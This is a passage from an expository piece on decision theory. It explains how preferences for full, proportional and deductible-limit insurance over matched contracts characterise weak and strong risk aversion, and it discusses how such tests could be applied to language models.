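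Maccheroni and colleagues describe the lemma as new, but for bounded payoffs it follows from an older theorem announced by Kwapień. *Full proof of Kwapień's theorem on representing bounded mean zero functions* (Ber, Borst and Sukochev, 2019) filled a gap in the original proof for functions with jumps. Maccheroni and colleagues also show that their economic result, Theorem 1, is as deep as the lemma, because any proof of it that didn't use the lemma would also prove the lemma. They tried to find such a proof and failed.

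When the states are equally likely, the construction reproduces the gamble in every state. In general, it produces only a gamble with the same distribution, so the proof needs law invariance to replace that gamble with the original, and transitivity to complete the comparison.

### No fair price and no utility function

Arrow and Pratt had already linked risk aversion to insurance, but they used a choice between full insurance at a fair premium and no insurance, which hardly anyone is offered. Theorem 1 holds for any premium, because the premium affects both options equally.

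The theorem also doesn't require expected utility, so it applies to buyers who distort probabilities, as the households in the deductible studies seemed to. It covers the main versions of prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge gains and losses separately, and preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. A tester therefore doesn't have to decide which of these theories fits a language model before testing whether it is weakly risk averse.

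If the agent does maximise expected utility, the familiar definition comes back quickly. Wang derives it from risks with two equally likely outcomes. Suppose she has 40 and an even chance of losing 20, and a contract that pays 20 costs 10. With full insurance she ends up with 30. With the matched contract, which pays if she doesn't suffer the loss, she ends up with 10 or 50. Propensity to full insurance then requires

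u(30) ≥ ½u(10) + ½u(50).

Other amounts give the same inequality for any two levels of wealth and their midpoint, which makes u concave.

Some critics of the Arrow–Pratt definition ask why a gamble should be compared with its average instead of, say, its median, which is 16 for the gamble in the example. Maccheroni and colleagues answer that their definition doesn't mention averages, and that the average emerges from the insurance choices. This matters for language models too, because a prompt about matched contracts doesn't have to mention expected value, though the model may still compute it. If the model follows the expected-value rule, it will rate the two contracts equally, and its answer will depend on how it breaks ties.

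Under the same assumptions, an agent that is always indifferent between full insurance and its matches is risk neutral, and one that always weakly prefers the matches is weakly risk seeking. Weak risk seeking and weak risk aversion both include neutrality, so a tester needs some strict preferences for full insurance to show that a model is risk averse rather than neutral.

One way to get them is to charge extra for full insurance. In the main example, the square-root agent would pay up to 2.6 more for full insurance than for the matched contract, because 22 − 2.6 = 19.4, her certainty equivalent. Maccheroni and colleagues use this extra payment to compare two agents, Ann and Bob. Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann if he prefers a sure amount to a gamble whenever she does. They prove that this holds exactly when Bob would pay at least as much extra as Ann for full insurance, whatever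 the existing risk and the matched contract. The result assumes that both like more money and that enough money can always persuade them to swap one payoff for another. It could easily be impossible to rank two models this way, if one paid more to avoid small risks and the other paid more to avoid large ones.

Initial wealth is less of a problem here than it was for estimating relative risk aversion. If the agent in the main example had 40 instead of 31, and the premium were 18 instead of 9, she would end up with the same amounts under each contract. The full definition covers all premiums, so an agent who satisfies it at one level of wealth satisfies it at every level. How much she would pay to avoid a risk can still depend on her wealth.

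### What choices of full insurance leave open

The definition covers every existing risk and every premium, so no finite set of questions can confirm that an agent would always weakly prefer full insurance. However, a single genuine preference for a matched contract is enough to show that she would not.

The tester also cannot fix one premium and vary only the loss. With an initial wealth of 31 and a premium of 9, full insurance always leaves 22, so the agent only compares 22 with gambles that average 22. She might avoid risk there but seek it in gambles that average 2,200. *Risk-insurance parity* proves that, if the premiums do not depend on the risk, full insurance characterises weak risk aversion only when the premiums come arbitrarily close to every possible number. In practice, a tester would vary the premium or the stated wealth to cover the range of outcomes that matter.

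The requirement is easier to meet in practice because real insurers set premiums by a rule. Maccheroni and colleagues show that a single rule is enough if raising the payment by a fixed amount in every state always raises the premium by a fixed multiple of that amount. A change in the existing risk changes the premium, and with it the certain outcome. The fair premium is one such rule, and so is the median loss, which *Risk-insurance parity* uses as an example. Giving the contracts away does not qualify, because the price never changes.

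Full insurance removes all the risk, so every comparison has a sure amount on one side. A model might satisfy the definition in every answer simply by choosing the option that gives the same result in every state. Its answers would then not be evidence of how it chooses when both options are uncertain.

Suppose an agent values a gamble with three equally likely outcomes at 65% of the worst outcome plus 5% of the middle one plus 30% of the best. This puts more weight on the worst outcome than the average does, and less on the other two, so the agent never prefers such a gamble to its average. It values the gamble of 7, 16 or 43 at 18.25, well below a sure 22, so it takes full insurance. But it values the gamble of 7, 10 or 49 at 19.75, and so prefers it to the first, even though the two gambles have the same average and the same worst outcome, and the second gamble's other two outcomes are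 further apart.

Under expected utility, an agent that always prefers receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble will also never prefer the more spread-out of two gambles with the same average. This is because all the notions of risk aversion then amount to concave utility, according to Cohen (1995) in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*. Without expected utility, the first preference doesn't guarantee the second, which is called strong risk aversion. To test a model for strong risk aversion, the tester has to offer insurance that reduces the risk without removing it.

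## Partial insurance and aversion to any added spread

Cover for a third of any loss is insurance of this kind. For the agent who has 31 and is equally likely to lose 21, 6 or nothing, one-third cover has a fair price of 3. Like one-third cover, a matched contract costs 3 and pays 7 if she loses 21, but it pays 2 if she loses nothing and 0 if she loses 6.

| | Loss of 21 | Loss of 6 | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|
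| One-third cover pays | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| She ends with | 14 | 24 | 28 |
| The matched contract pays | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| She ends with | 14 | 22 | 30 |

Both contracts leave her with 22 on average. Neither makes the outcome certain, so a language model can't pass just by picking a sure amount. If the large loss occurs, she has 14 with either contract. Otherwise she has 22 or 30 with the matched contract and 24 or 28 with the other, so her choice depends on whether she minds the wider spread.

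### Mean-preserving spreads

When the states are equally likely, changing payoffs of 24 and 28 to 22 and 30 is a mean-preserving spread. The simplest spread of this kind takes money away in one state and adds the same amount in another, where the agent was already at least as well off. Larger spreads combine several of these steps. A strongly risk-averse agent never prefers a spread to the original gamble. Since every gamble is a spread of its own average, such an agent is also weakly risk averse.

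Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three definitions of "riskier" agree for gambles with the same average and bounded payoffs. The first is that the riskier gamble has more weight in its tails, which is the idea behind spreads. The second is that it amounts to the other gamble plus noise that averages zero whatever the other gamble pays. The third is that every agent with a concave utility function likes it no better than the other gamble.

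The noise in the example replaces 24 with a gamble that pays 22 with probability 3/4 and 30 with probability 1/4, which averages 24. It replaces 28 with a gamble that pays 30 with probability 3/4 and 22 with probability 1/4, which averages 28. If 24 and 28 were equally likely, 22 and 30 are now equally likely.

Rothschild and Stiglitz's fourth description, a higher variance, is not equivalent to the others. A gamble that pays 12, 12 or 42 with equal probability has a variance of 200, while one that pays 4, 31 or 31 has a variance of 162. Both average 22, and the square-root agent prefers the one with the higher variance because its worst outcome is 12 instead of 4. Neither gamble is a spread of the other, so a strongly risk-averse agent may choose either. A tester who assumed that higher variance means more risk would misread the square-root agent's choice.

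### Proportional and deductible-limit contracts

As before, the agent's loss is −w. Proportional insurance with a coverage share of α pays −αw. Propensity to proportional insurance requires

w + (−αw − π) ≿ w + (h − π)

for every existing risk w, every premium π, every share α above 0 and up to 1, and every h that pays the same amounts as −αw with the same probabilities. A deductible-limit contract pays

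min{max(−w − d, 0), m}

where d is the deductible and m is the limit. Propensity to deductible-limit insurance is the same requirement with this payment in place of −αw, for every deductible and limit.

Maccheroni and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that each of these requirements is equivalent to strong risk aversion. They assume transitivity and law invariance, as in the theorem on full insurance, and add continuity. Continuity means that if two options gradually change towards their limits, and an agent weakly prefers the first to the second throughout, she also weakly prefers the first at the limit.

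Their Theorem 3 extends the equivalence to any contract whose payment never falls as the loss grows, even if it pays different amounts on equal losses. It also covers choices between two matched contracts when neither is insurance in this sense. In the full-insurance example, one contract paid 21 after the large loss, nothing after the small one and 6 if there was no loss. Another paid 0, 6 and 21 in the same states. The first is the better hedge because it pays more when the agent is worst off, and a strongly risk-averse agent must weakly prefer it.

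Maccheroni and colleagues suggest that the popularity of proportional and deductible-limit contracts may support the hypothesis that most policyholders are strongly risk averse. The support is weak because insurers have their own reasons to sell these contracts. Deductibles save the cost of handling small claims, and making patients pay a share discourages them from overusing health care. Policyholders also rarely, if ever, choose between matched contracts.

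### Building two contracts from a spread

A strongly risk-averse agent prefers partial insurance to its matches because the matches add spread to her outcomes. Suppose the insurer swaps its payments in two equally likely states, so that the larger payment goes with the smaller loss. The agent's worse outcome is then lower than both of the old ones, and her better outcome is higher than both. Her average outcome stays the same, so the swap is a mean-preserving spread. When all the states are equally likely, a series of such swaps turns the insurance contract into any of its matches.

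For the converse, Maccheroni and colleagues begin with a gamble and a spread of it, and work back to an insurance problem that produces both. Suppose two outcomes are D apart and the spread moves each of them a further δ outwards. The coverage share they need is

α = δ / (δ + D)

In the example, D is 4 and δ is 2, so the share is one third. With one-third cover, the agent bears two thirds of any loss, so outcomes that are 4 apart come from losses that are 6 apart. The insurer's payments on those losses differ by 2. If the contract swaps the payments, so that the smaller loss gets the larger payment, the worse outcome falls by 2 and the better one rises by 2. This is the added spread we started with.

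The same spread can come from a deductible-limit contract on a different existing risk. Her wealth is still 31 and the price is still 3, but the possible losses are now 16, 6 and 0. A contract with a deductible of 4 and a limit of 2 pays 2 after either loss and leaves her with 14, 24 or 28. A matched contract that pays 2 if she has the large loss or no loss leaves her with 14, 22 or 30. A tester can therefore offer a model the same choice of outcomes using two different insurance products.

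Once every simple spread has its pair of contracts, the result extends to larger spreads by transitivity. The proportional case needs an extra step when the two outcomes start out equal. D is then zero and the formula gives a share of 1, but full insurance would also remove the differences between all the other outcomes. Maccheroni and colleagues therefore first move the two outcomes slightly apart, apply the construction to the rest of the spread, and then let the initial gap shrink to zero. This is one of the steps that require continuity.

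### Why the two kinds of aversion coincide under expected utility

The independence axiom of expected utility requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer a one-third chance of A to a one-third chance of B, if the remaining two-thirds chance gives the same outcomes in both cases. In *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk, risk attitudes and applications*, Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004) ask whether a dislike of spreading two outcomes apart persists when those outcomes are only part of a larger gamble, and independence guarantees that it does.

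Under independence, weak risk aversion implies strong risk aversion, and describing a spread as added noise shows why. A weakly risk-averse agent prefers a sure 24 to a gamble on 22 and 30 that averages 24, and a sure 28 to a gamble on the same two amounts that averages 28. One-third cover leaves her with 14, 24 or 28. If we replace the 24 and then the 28 with these gambles, independence implies that she likes the result no better at either step. The replacements produce the matched contract, which leaves her with 14, 22 or 30, so she must weakly prefer one-third cover. The same argument works for every spread, because every spread amounts to added noise.

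Partial insurance can still help a tester compare two expected-utility maximisers. Chateauneuf and colleagues, citing Stephen Ross, note that the more risk-averse of two such agents will accept any full insurance that the other accepts, but may turn down partial insurance that the other would buy. Ross therefore proposed a stricter definition of "more risk averse". Maccheroni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one agent is more risk averse than another in this stricter sense exactly when it would always pay at least as much extra as the other to get partial insurance instead of a match.

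### An agent that takes full cover and rejects partial cover

Rank-dependent theories, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, drop the independence axiom. The weight an agent gives an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes. For three equally likely outcomes, from worst to best, and linear utility, the formula in Cohen becomes

V = x₁ + f(2/3)(x₂ − x₁) + f(1/3)(x₃ − x₂)

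The agent counts the worst outcome in full, since she gets at least that much. She then adds the possible improvements, each multiplied by a transformed probability of getting it.

The agent with weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30 on the worst, middle and best outcomes follows this rule. It treats a two-thirds chance of doing better than the worst as 0.35, and a one-third chance of the best as 0.30. As we saw, this agent never prefers a match to full insurance, but it values one-third cover and the matched contract at

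14 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.30 × 4 = 18.7

14 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.30 × 8 = 19.2

and it takes the matched contract. Moving one unit from the middle outcome to the best costs it 0.05 and gains it 0.30. This agent is weakly but not strongly risk averse.

The agent's preference for this spread depends on the other possible outcomes. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of 24 or 28, and the agent treats an even chance of the higher outcome as 0.325, halfway between 0.30 and 0.35. It would value this gamble at 25.3 and an even chance of 22 or 30 at 24.6, so it would prefer the smaller spread. Adding the possibility of 14 to both gambles reverses this preference, which violates independence.

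A tester could easily miss that the agent doesn't avoid every added spread. One-third cover has five matched contracts, one for each other way of distributing payments of 7, 2 and 0 over the three states. The agent prefers one-third cover to all of them except the mildest. The harshest, which pays 7 when there is no loss and nothing after the large one, leaves the agent with 7, 24 or 35, and the agent values it at only 16.25. Mild matches made a modest dislike of risk hard to detect with full insurance, but here a tester who left them out would wrongly conclude that the agent avoids every added spread.

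The mildest match also has a drawback. The square-root agent, who is strongly risk averse, values one-third cover the same as a sure 21.57 and the matched contract the same as a sure 21.50. If her answers varied between runs, a difference this small might well not show.

A sensible agent may not have to be strongly risk averse. Cohen gives an example from Landsberger and Meilijson in which one gamble almost always wins or loses 1,000, but has one chance in 1,000 of losing 2 million and one in 1,000 of winning 2 million. A second gamble almost always pays nothing but doubles the chances of winning and losing 2 million. The second is a spread of the first, although it brings nearly all outcomes closer to the average. Cohen thinks many weakly risk-averse people would choose the second. Someone worried about losing 2 million might not, but choosing it doesn't seem like a mistake.

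Strong risk aversion also reveals more than weak risk aversion about how an agent values money. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) reviews a theorem of Chew, Karni and Safra that a rank-dependent agent is strongly risk averse if and only if its utility function is concave and f is convex. When three outcomes are equally likely, a convex f never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one, so f is not convex if it gives one outcome a weight of 0.05 and the next better one 0.30. Weak risk aversion does not require concave utility. Cohen gives the example of an agent with outcomes between 0 and 1 and a utility of x², so that each further unit is worth more to it than the last. This agent is still weakly risk averse if it treats every probability p as p² or less. A rank-dependent agent's choice of full insurance therefore cannot show whether it values extra money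 less as it gets richer.

### One proportional contract is enough

Theorem 2 requires the tester to vary the coverage share, the premium and the existing risk. Côté, Wang and Wu proved in *Risk-insurance parity* (revised November 2026) that varying the existing risk alone is enough. They fix one premium and any one coverage share strictly between 0 and 1. If an agent with continuous, transitive and law-invariant preferences weakly prefers that contract to its matches for every existing risk, the agent is strongly risk averse.

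With the same one-third cover, price of 3 and initial wealth of 31, an agent that passes must weakly prefer a final wealth of 14, 24 or 28 to one of 14, 22 or 30. If the possible losses are instead 21, 4.5 and 1.5, one-third cover leaves 14, 25 or 27. Exchanging the last two insurance payments leaves 14, 24 or 28, so the agent must also weakly prefer 14, 25 or 27 to 14, 24 or 28. Other sets of possible losses continue the sequence.

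| The agent must weakly prefer | To | Gap between the upper two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 24, 28 | 14, 22, 30 | from 8 to 4 |
| 14, 25, 27 | 14, 24, 28 | from 4 to 2 |
| 14, 25.5, 26.5 | 14, 25, 27 | from 2 to 1 |

The gap halves each time. By transitivity and continuity, the agent must weakly prefer 14, 26 or 26 to the gamble of 14, 22 or 30. With another coverage share α, the gap shrinks to (1 − α)/(1 + α) of its previous size. The proof then uses Dillenberger and Segal's result that an agent is strongly risk averse if it never likes splitting one outcome into two equally likely outcomes on either side of it.

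This argument always goes from a wider gamble to a narrower one, and *Risk-insurance parity* shows that it fails in the other direction. The paper constructs an agent that dislikes any sufficiently large spread but likes some small ones. For every gamble, a tester could find a spread that this agent rejects, but the agent isn't strongly risk averse. A model that turns down a few very wide gambles may still accept narrower ones.

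The result makes a test simpler to write, although no finite set of questions can cover every existing risk. The tester can describe one policy at one price and change only the risk. The price can follow the usual kinds of pricing rule, including the fair premium.

For other contracts whose payment rises continuously and strictly with the loss, one contract at a fixed premium is enough if and only if the cost left to the buyer, counting the premium, can take every value. If a policy never left the buyer bearing more than 10, for example, we could learn nothing from the agent's choices about spreads of gambles in which it might lose 20. Adding a few more policies doesn't help if each leaves out some range, even if together they cover every value, because no single policy covers all the outcomes of some gambles.

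Deductible-limit contracts need more variation. The tester can fix the deductible and the limit, but must offer premiums that come arbitrarily close to every number. The premium has to vary because such a contract narrows differences in final wealth only among losses between the deductible and the point where the limit applies, and changing the premium moves that range to a different level of final wealth.

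At fixed premiums, a set of contracts characterises weak risk aversion only if every contract in the set is full insurance, because including any partial contract would exclude some weakly risk-averse agents.

### Deductibles without limits, and limits without deductibles

Some partial contracts test for a weaker property than strong risk aversion. Suppose the agent with weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30 can buy cover above a deductible of 6, with no limit, at a price of 5. The contract pays 15 after the loss of 21 and nothing otherwise. It leaves the agent with 20 after the large loss, 20 after the small loss and 26 after no loss, which the agent values at 21.8. A matched contract that pays 15 only when there is no loss leaves 5, 20 and 41 in the same three cases, which the agent values at 16.55. If the 15 is paid only after the small loss, the value is 15.05. The agent therefore chooses the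 insurance over both alternatives, although it rejected one-third cover.

If we draw its function f as straight lines between the values given above, it passes every test of this kind. A deductible without a limit caps what the buyer can lose, so any match that leaves a different set of outcomes makes her worst outcome worse. *Risk-insurance parity* proves that always weakly preferring such contracts is equivalent to disliking every spread that worsens only the worst outcomes, provided the test includes enough contracts for premium plus deductible to come arbitrarily close to every number. The paper calls this dislike of such spreads right-handle risk aversion, because it plots the largest losses on the right. Someone with this attitude may insure her house and still enjoy gambling with small amounts.

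When the tester varies the premium in the same way, contracts with a limit but no deductible define the mirror image, left-handle risk aversion. This is a dislike of spreads that improve only the best outcomes. The paper's example is someone who prefers a cheap lottery ticket with a small jackpot to an expensive one with a large jackpot when both have the same expected gain.

The rank-dependent agent fails here. A limit of 6 at a price of 4 pays 6 after either loss and leaves the agent with 12, 27 or 27, which it values at 17.25. A match that pays 6 after the large loss or if there is no loss leaves it with 12, 21 or 33, which it values at 18.75. The agent therefore prefers the match, which lowers the middle outcome by 6 and raises the best outcome by 6.

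The paper gives an exact condition on f for each attitude, for rank-dependent agents with linear utility. When there are three equally likely outcomes and straight lines connect the values of f, the conditions reduce to simple comparisons of the weights.

| Attitude | Insurance that characterises it | Condition on the weights | Weights of 0.65, 0.05, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Full | worst at least ⅓, best at most ⅓ | Pass |
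| Right-handle | Deductible only | worst at least as high as middle, best at most ⅓ | Pass |
| Left-handle | Limit only | worst at least ⅓, middle at least as high as best | Fail |
| Strong | Proportional | worst at least as high as middle, middle at least as high as best | Fail |

An agent that meets both handle conditions must also meet the strong one when there are only three outcomes, but not when there are four. Suppose an agent's weights are 0.45, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10, from worst outcome to best, and f again consists of straight lines. This agent passes every deductible-only and limit-only test, yet it values a gamble of 10, 20, 24 or 34 at 17.9 and the more spread-out gamble of 10, 18, 26 or 34 at 18. Neither kind of contract tests for this added spread, because it doesn't change the best and worst outcomes. A proportional contract does test for it.

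## The assumptions behind the test

The equivalences between insurance and risk aversion assume that preferences are transitive and law invariant and, for strong risk aversion, continuous. A tester relies on these assumptions mainly when a model passes, to draw a conclusion about gambles in general from its record of choosing insurance. A matched contract leaves the model with the same average as the insurance and at least as much spread, so a strict preference for the matched contract directly violates the definition of weak risk aversion if the insurance was full, or of strong risk aversion if it was partial.

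### Transitivity

The proof for partial insurance extends results from small spreads to large ones by chaining comparisons, which assumes that preferences are transitive. Suppose an agent prefers an equal chance of 14, 24 or 28 to an equal chance of 14, 22 or 30, and prefers the second gamble to an equal chance of 12, 22 or 32. A tester can offer the first choice with one-third cover and the second with one-ninth cover. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the two answers imply that it prefers the first gamble to the third. No single proportional contract offers a choice between those two gambles, so the test doesn't check this preference directly. An agent with cyclic preferences could choose the third gamble over the first and still pass.

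Full insurance is less exposed to this problem because each choice directly compares a gamble with its average. When the states are equally likely, the proof requires transitivity only to extend the result to gambles that depend on other events.

Cycles without simpler contradictions seem to be rare in people. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had students choose 50 portfolios each, and 83.9% were inconsistent at least once. All of the inconsistent students made at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other. Cycles were also rare in the language models that Buchanan and Foster tested. A tester can still guard against them by asking the model to make a few of the end-to-end comparisons without any insurance.

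### Law invariance

Law invariance concerns two different prospects, such as a contract that pays 1 after heavy rain and another that pays 1 after an equally likely drought. Description invariance concerns a single prospect in two wordings, such as "pays 1 after heavy rain" and "pays 1 if rainfall is excessive". A model could satisfy either assumption and violate the other. It might always choose the rain contract, however the contracts are worded, or it might treat rain and drought alike but choose differently when the prompt calls the premium a fee.

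A law-invariant farmer with no crop this year would find rain cover and drought cover equally good, so a tester can use this choice as a control. An indifferent model still has to name one, so the tester should also make each contract slightly cheaper in turn. A law-invariant model that prefers more money will choose the cheaper one each time. A model that pays extra for rain cover when the farmer has no crop is responding to the event itself. A tester who wrote prompts only about grape growers would call such a model risk averse.

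A preference for one event can be reasonable. Food may cost more in a drought, for example, which would make money worth more then. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that standard expected utility excludes such state-dependent value, although an agent might well have greater needs in some states. A model may also doubt the stated odds, or dislike not knowing them. According to Andrews, models avoided unknown probabilities in the tests in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). It is safer to state the odds and to use events with no other consequences, such as draws of numbered balls.

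People often fail a version of this control. Suppose rain and drought are equally likely, and a person with 10 to spend can buy claims that each pay 1 if their event happens. Rain claims cost 1 and drought claims cost 2. She buys 2 rain claims and 4 drought claims, spending all 10. Buying 4 rain claims and 2 drought claims would have given her the same even chance of receiving 2 or 4 for only 8, so nobody who is law invariant and prefers more money to less would make her choice.

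Dembo and colleagues used budgets like this with three equally likely events and scored how well each student's 50 choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.95 means shrinking every budget by 5% would remove all the contradictions.

| The choices have to fit | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some ranking of the portfolios in which more money is better | 63.1% |
| A ranking that is also law invariant | 28.0% |
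| Expected utility | 16.1% |

More students failed the test at law invariance than at expected utility, the assumption economists have argued about most. Dembo and colleagues suggest treating failures of law invariance as mistakes, and many of the students who failed there may have had no real preference for one event over another. The tester can repeat the question to a language model and see whether the errors favour the same event each time.

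### Adding the contract to the loss

Two matched contracts are the same lottery when considered separately from the existing loss. An agent that considers only the contracts therefore has no reason to prefer either, however much it dislikes risk.

Either narrow framing or correlation neglect will make an agent indifferent between any two matched contracts. Under narrow framing, the agent evaluates the contract and ignores the existing loss. Under correlation neglect, it considers the loss but treats the contract's payments as independent of the loss.

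Maccheroni and colleagues call an agent dependence neutral if, whenever f and g have the same distribution, it is indifferent between w + f and w + g for every existing risk w. This extends law invariance to situations where the agent already bears a risk, and is a much stronger requirement. Their Proposition 2 shows that, among agents with transitive and law-invariant preferences, the dependence-neutral ones are exactly the risk-neutral ones. A risk-neutral agent finds w + f and w + g as good as their averages, which are equal. Conversely, a dependence-neutral agent is indifferent between full insurance and all its matches, which is enough to make it risk neutral. If it also prefers more money to less, it ranks prospects by their averages.

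The test will therefore classify an agent that overlooks correlation as risk neutral, which may be wrong. If the same agent were offered a plain choice between a sure 22 and an equal chance of 7, 16 or 43, as in the main example of full insurance, it might well take the 22. This doesn't contradict the proposition, which assumes that the agent has a single ranking of final outcomes. This agent doesn't have one, because its choice depends on whether someone else has already added up the amounts.

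The tester can therefore ask each question twice, once with the loss and the contracts listed separately and once with only the final amounts. A risk-neutral model will be indifferent both times, while a risk-averse model that overlooks correlation will be indifferent only when the loss and the contracts are listed separately and it has to add them up itself.

A single question can also separate the two. Suppose the agent owns something worth 20 and has an even chance of losing it. The agent can choose, for free, either a guaranteed payment of 15 or a contract that pays 40 if the loss happens.

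| | After the loss | If no loss |
|---|---|---|
| With the sure 15 | 15 | 35 |
| With the contract | 40 | 20 |

After the loss is included, the contract leaves the agent with an even chance of 20 or 40, which is better than the even chance of 15 or 35 it would have by taking the sure 15. A risk-neutral agent takes the contract, and so does a risk-averse agent that combines the payment with the loss. The square-root agent values the contract at only 10 if it ignores the loss, so it takes the sure 15. It makes the same mistake if it accounts for the loss but treats the payment as unrelated to it.

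People make mistakes of this kind when they face two risky decisions at once. In a well-known problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (here with smaller amounts), people tend to choose a sure gain of 24 over a 25% chance of gaining 100, and a 75% chance of losing 100 over a sure loss of 75. Together these choices give a 25% chance of gaining 24 and a 75% chance of losing 76. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of gaining 25 and a 75% chance of losing 75, which is better by 1 in either case. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) cites experiments by Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people frequently made such dominated choices, as they would if they considered each decision separately.

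The same paper shows that an agent with exponential utility can make each decision separately without making a dominated choice, if its sources of income are independent of each other. A tester who used only independent gambles could therefore miss narrow framing in such an agent. Insurance payments depend on the loss, so this exception doesn't apply to the agent in the question above.

Some evidence suggests that language models overlook correlation, but none of it comes from insurance. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) had models trade shares. GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to put large amounts into pairs that move almost in step, such as Alphabet's two classes of shares, which had a correlation of 0.994. It requested a combined weight of 1.6 in that pair, but a separate risk control approved less than 0.11. Gemini made the same kind of error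 on a smaller scale. The models mostly justified their trades by the momentum of individual companies or by broad arguments about a sector, and rarely mentioned diversification. The paper calls this a correlation blind spot. That seems plausible, though a trader who was very confident about Alphabet might also buy both classes.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models and people learned from feedback which of two options paid more. Both did better when the two payoffs rose and fell together. When the payoffs moved in opposite directions, most of the models chose the better option only about half the time. This shows that correlation affects how models learn, but neither experiment gave the model an existing loss to hedge. It is therefore unclear whether a model that can add a payoff to an existing loss when asked will do so unprompted while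 choosing a policy.

### Continuity

The argument that one proportional contract is enough to test for strong risk aversion assumes continuity. Each choice halves the gap between the upper two outcomes but never closes it, so continuity is needed to extend the result to a gap of zero.

Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail. For example, an agent might value a gamble with three equally likely outcomes at its worst outcome, but subtract a tenth of the gap between the worst outcome and the other two when those two are exactly equal and higher. This agent never prefers a match to one-third cover, because every match that changes the set of outcomes lowers the worst one by more than the amount subtracted. Yet it values a gamble on 14, 26 or 26 at 12.8 and a gamble on 14, 25.5 or 26.5 at 14, so it prefers the more spread-out gamble.

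No finite set of answers can show that a model violates continuity. Andrews notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. The tester can look for sudden changes, for example by replacing two outcomes of 26 with 25.99 and 26.01, but a very steep continuous preference would produce the same answers. Continuity is probably the least worrying assumption, as long as the test includes some near-ties.

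### What a finite set of choices can establish

One reliable preference for a matched contract can refute the claim that an agent always prefers insurance, but no finite set of choices can prove it. A pass shows only that the model's answers are compatible with risk aversion. How strongly a pass supports risk aversion depends on which other agents would also have passed.

An agent that answers at random will choose the insurance in all ten questions about once in a thousand tests, but an agent that follows a systematic rule may pass much more often. The agent with weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, for example, preferred one-third cover to four of its five matches. If that proportion held for other existing risks, and the tester picked one match at random for each question, the agent would pass all ten questions 11% of the time.

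Economists have worked on this problem for decades, using budget choices like the one between rain and drought claims. Suppose the person who bought 2 rain claims and 4 drought claims later finds the two prices reversed, and buys 4 rain claims and 2 drought claims. Each time, she spends 10 when the other combination would have cost 8. If she prefers more money to less, her first choice implies that she prefers the first combination, and her second implies the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of choices. A theorem Sidney Afriat published in 1967 shows that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. In this example, the contradiction disappears if we shrink both budgets by a fifth, so her score is 0.8.

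In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) used this test on 93 people, who each divided money between two events 50 times. Most scored close to 1. The researchers also simulated 25,000 random choosers to see how easily someone could pass by luck. These averaged 0.60 over 50 choices, but they can pass more easily when there are fewer choices, so a short test can be weak.

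| Choices per random chooser | Perfectly consistent | Scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

GARP allows any consistent ranking, including one that favours rain for its own sake. Expected utility is more demanding, and economists used to test it by assuming a particular formula for utility. Polisson, Quah and Renou removed the need for a formula in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Suppose someone chose portfolios that pay 2 or 4, 6 or 1, and 4 or 3. The method takes the amounts that occur, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and adds 0. Polisson and colleagues prove that the person's choices fit expected utility if we can assign increasing utilities to these six numbers so that each chosen portfolio beats every other affordable combination of them.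 A computer can check this quickly because the conditions are a finite list of linear inequalities.

With insurance contracts the check is even simpler, because each answer compares only two options. The rank-dependent agent preferred an even chance of 24 or 28 to an even chance of 22 or 30, but the opposite once both gambles included 14 as a third equally likely outcome. Expected utility would require

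u(24) + u(28) > u(22) + u(30)

from the first choice and the opposite from the second. Two answers are thus enough to rule out every utility function at once.

In the data that Polisson and colleagues examined, around half of the people who passed GARP at a reasonable threshold also fitted expected utility. About a quarter did among the students in *Ever Since Allais*, where using three events made the test harder. For 85.1% of those students, however, the more basic requirements reduced consistency more than the further step to expected utility did.

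Results also differ when people do not know the probabilities. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) found that most people's choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility with subjective probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. The two results are compatible, since choices may be only partly consistent with expected utility in both settings.

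Budget tests reveal little about whether someone likes risk. If two events are equally likely and the claim on one is cheaper, a risk-neutral agent and a risk-loving expected-utility maximiser both spend everything on the cheaper claim, and both get perfect scores. A choice between matched contracts distinguishes them, because only the risk seeker strictly prefers the wider spread.

### Consistency tests on language models

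In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets in four areas: risk, choices over time, sharing money with others, and food. Andrews reports that its average score exceeded 0.997 in each, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. Andrews also notes that the tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A model that always divided its money equally would also score 1, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence of how the model treats risk.

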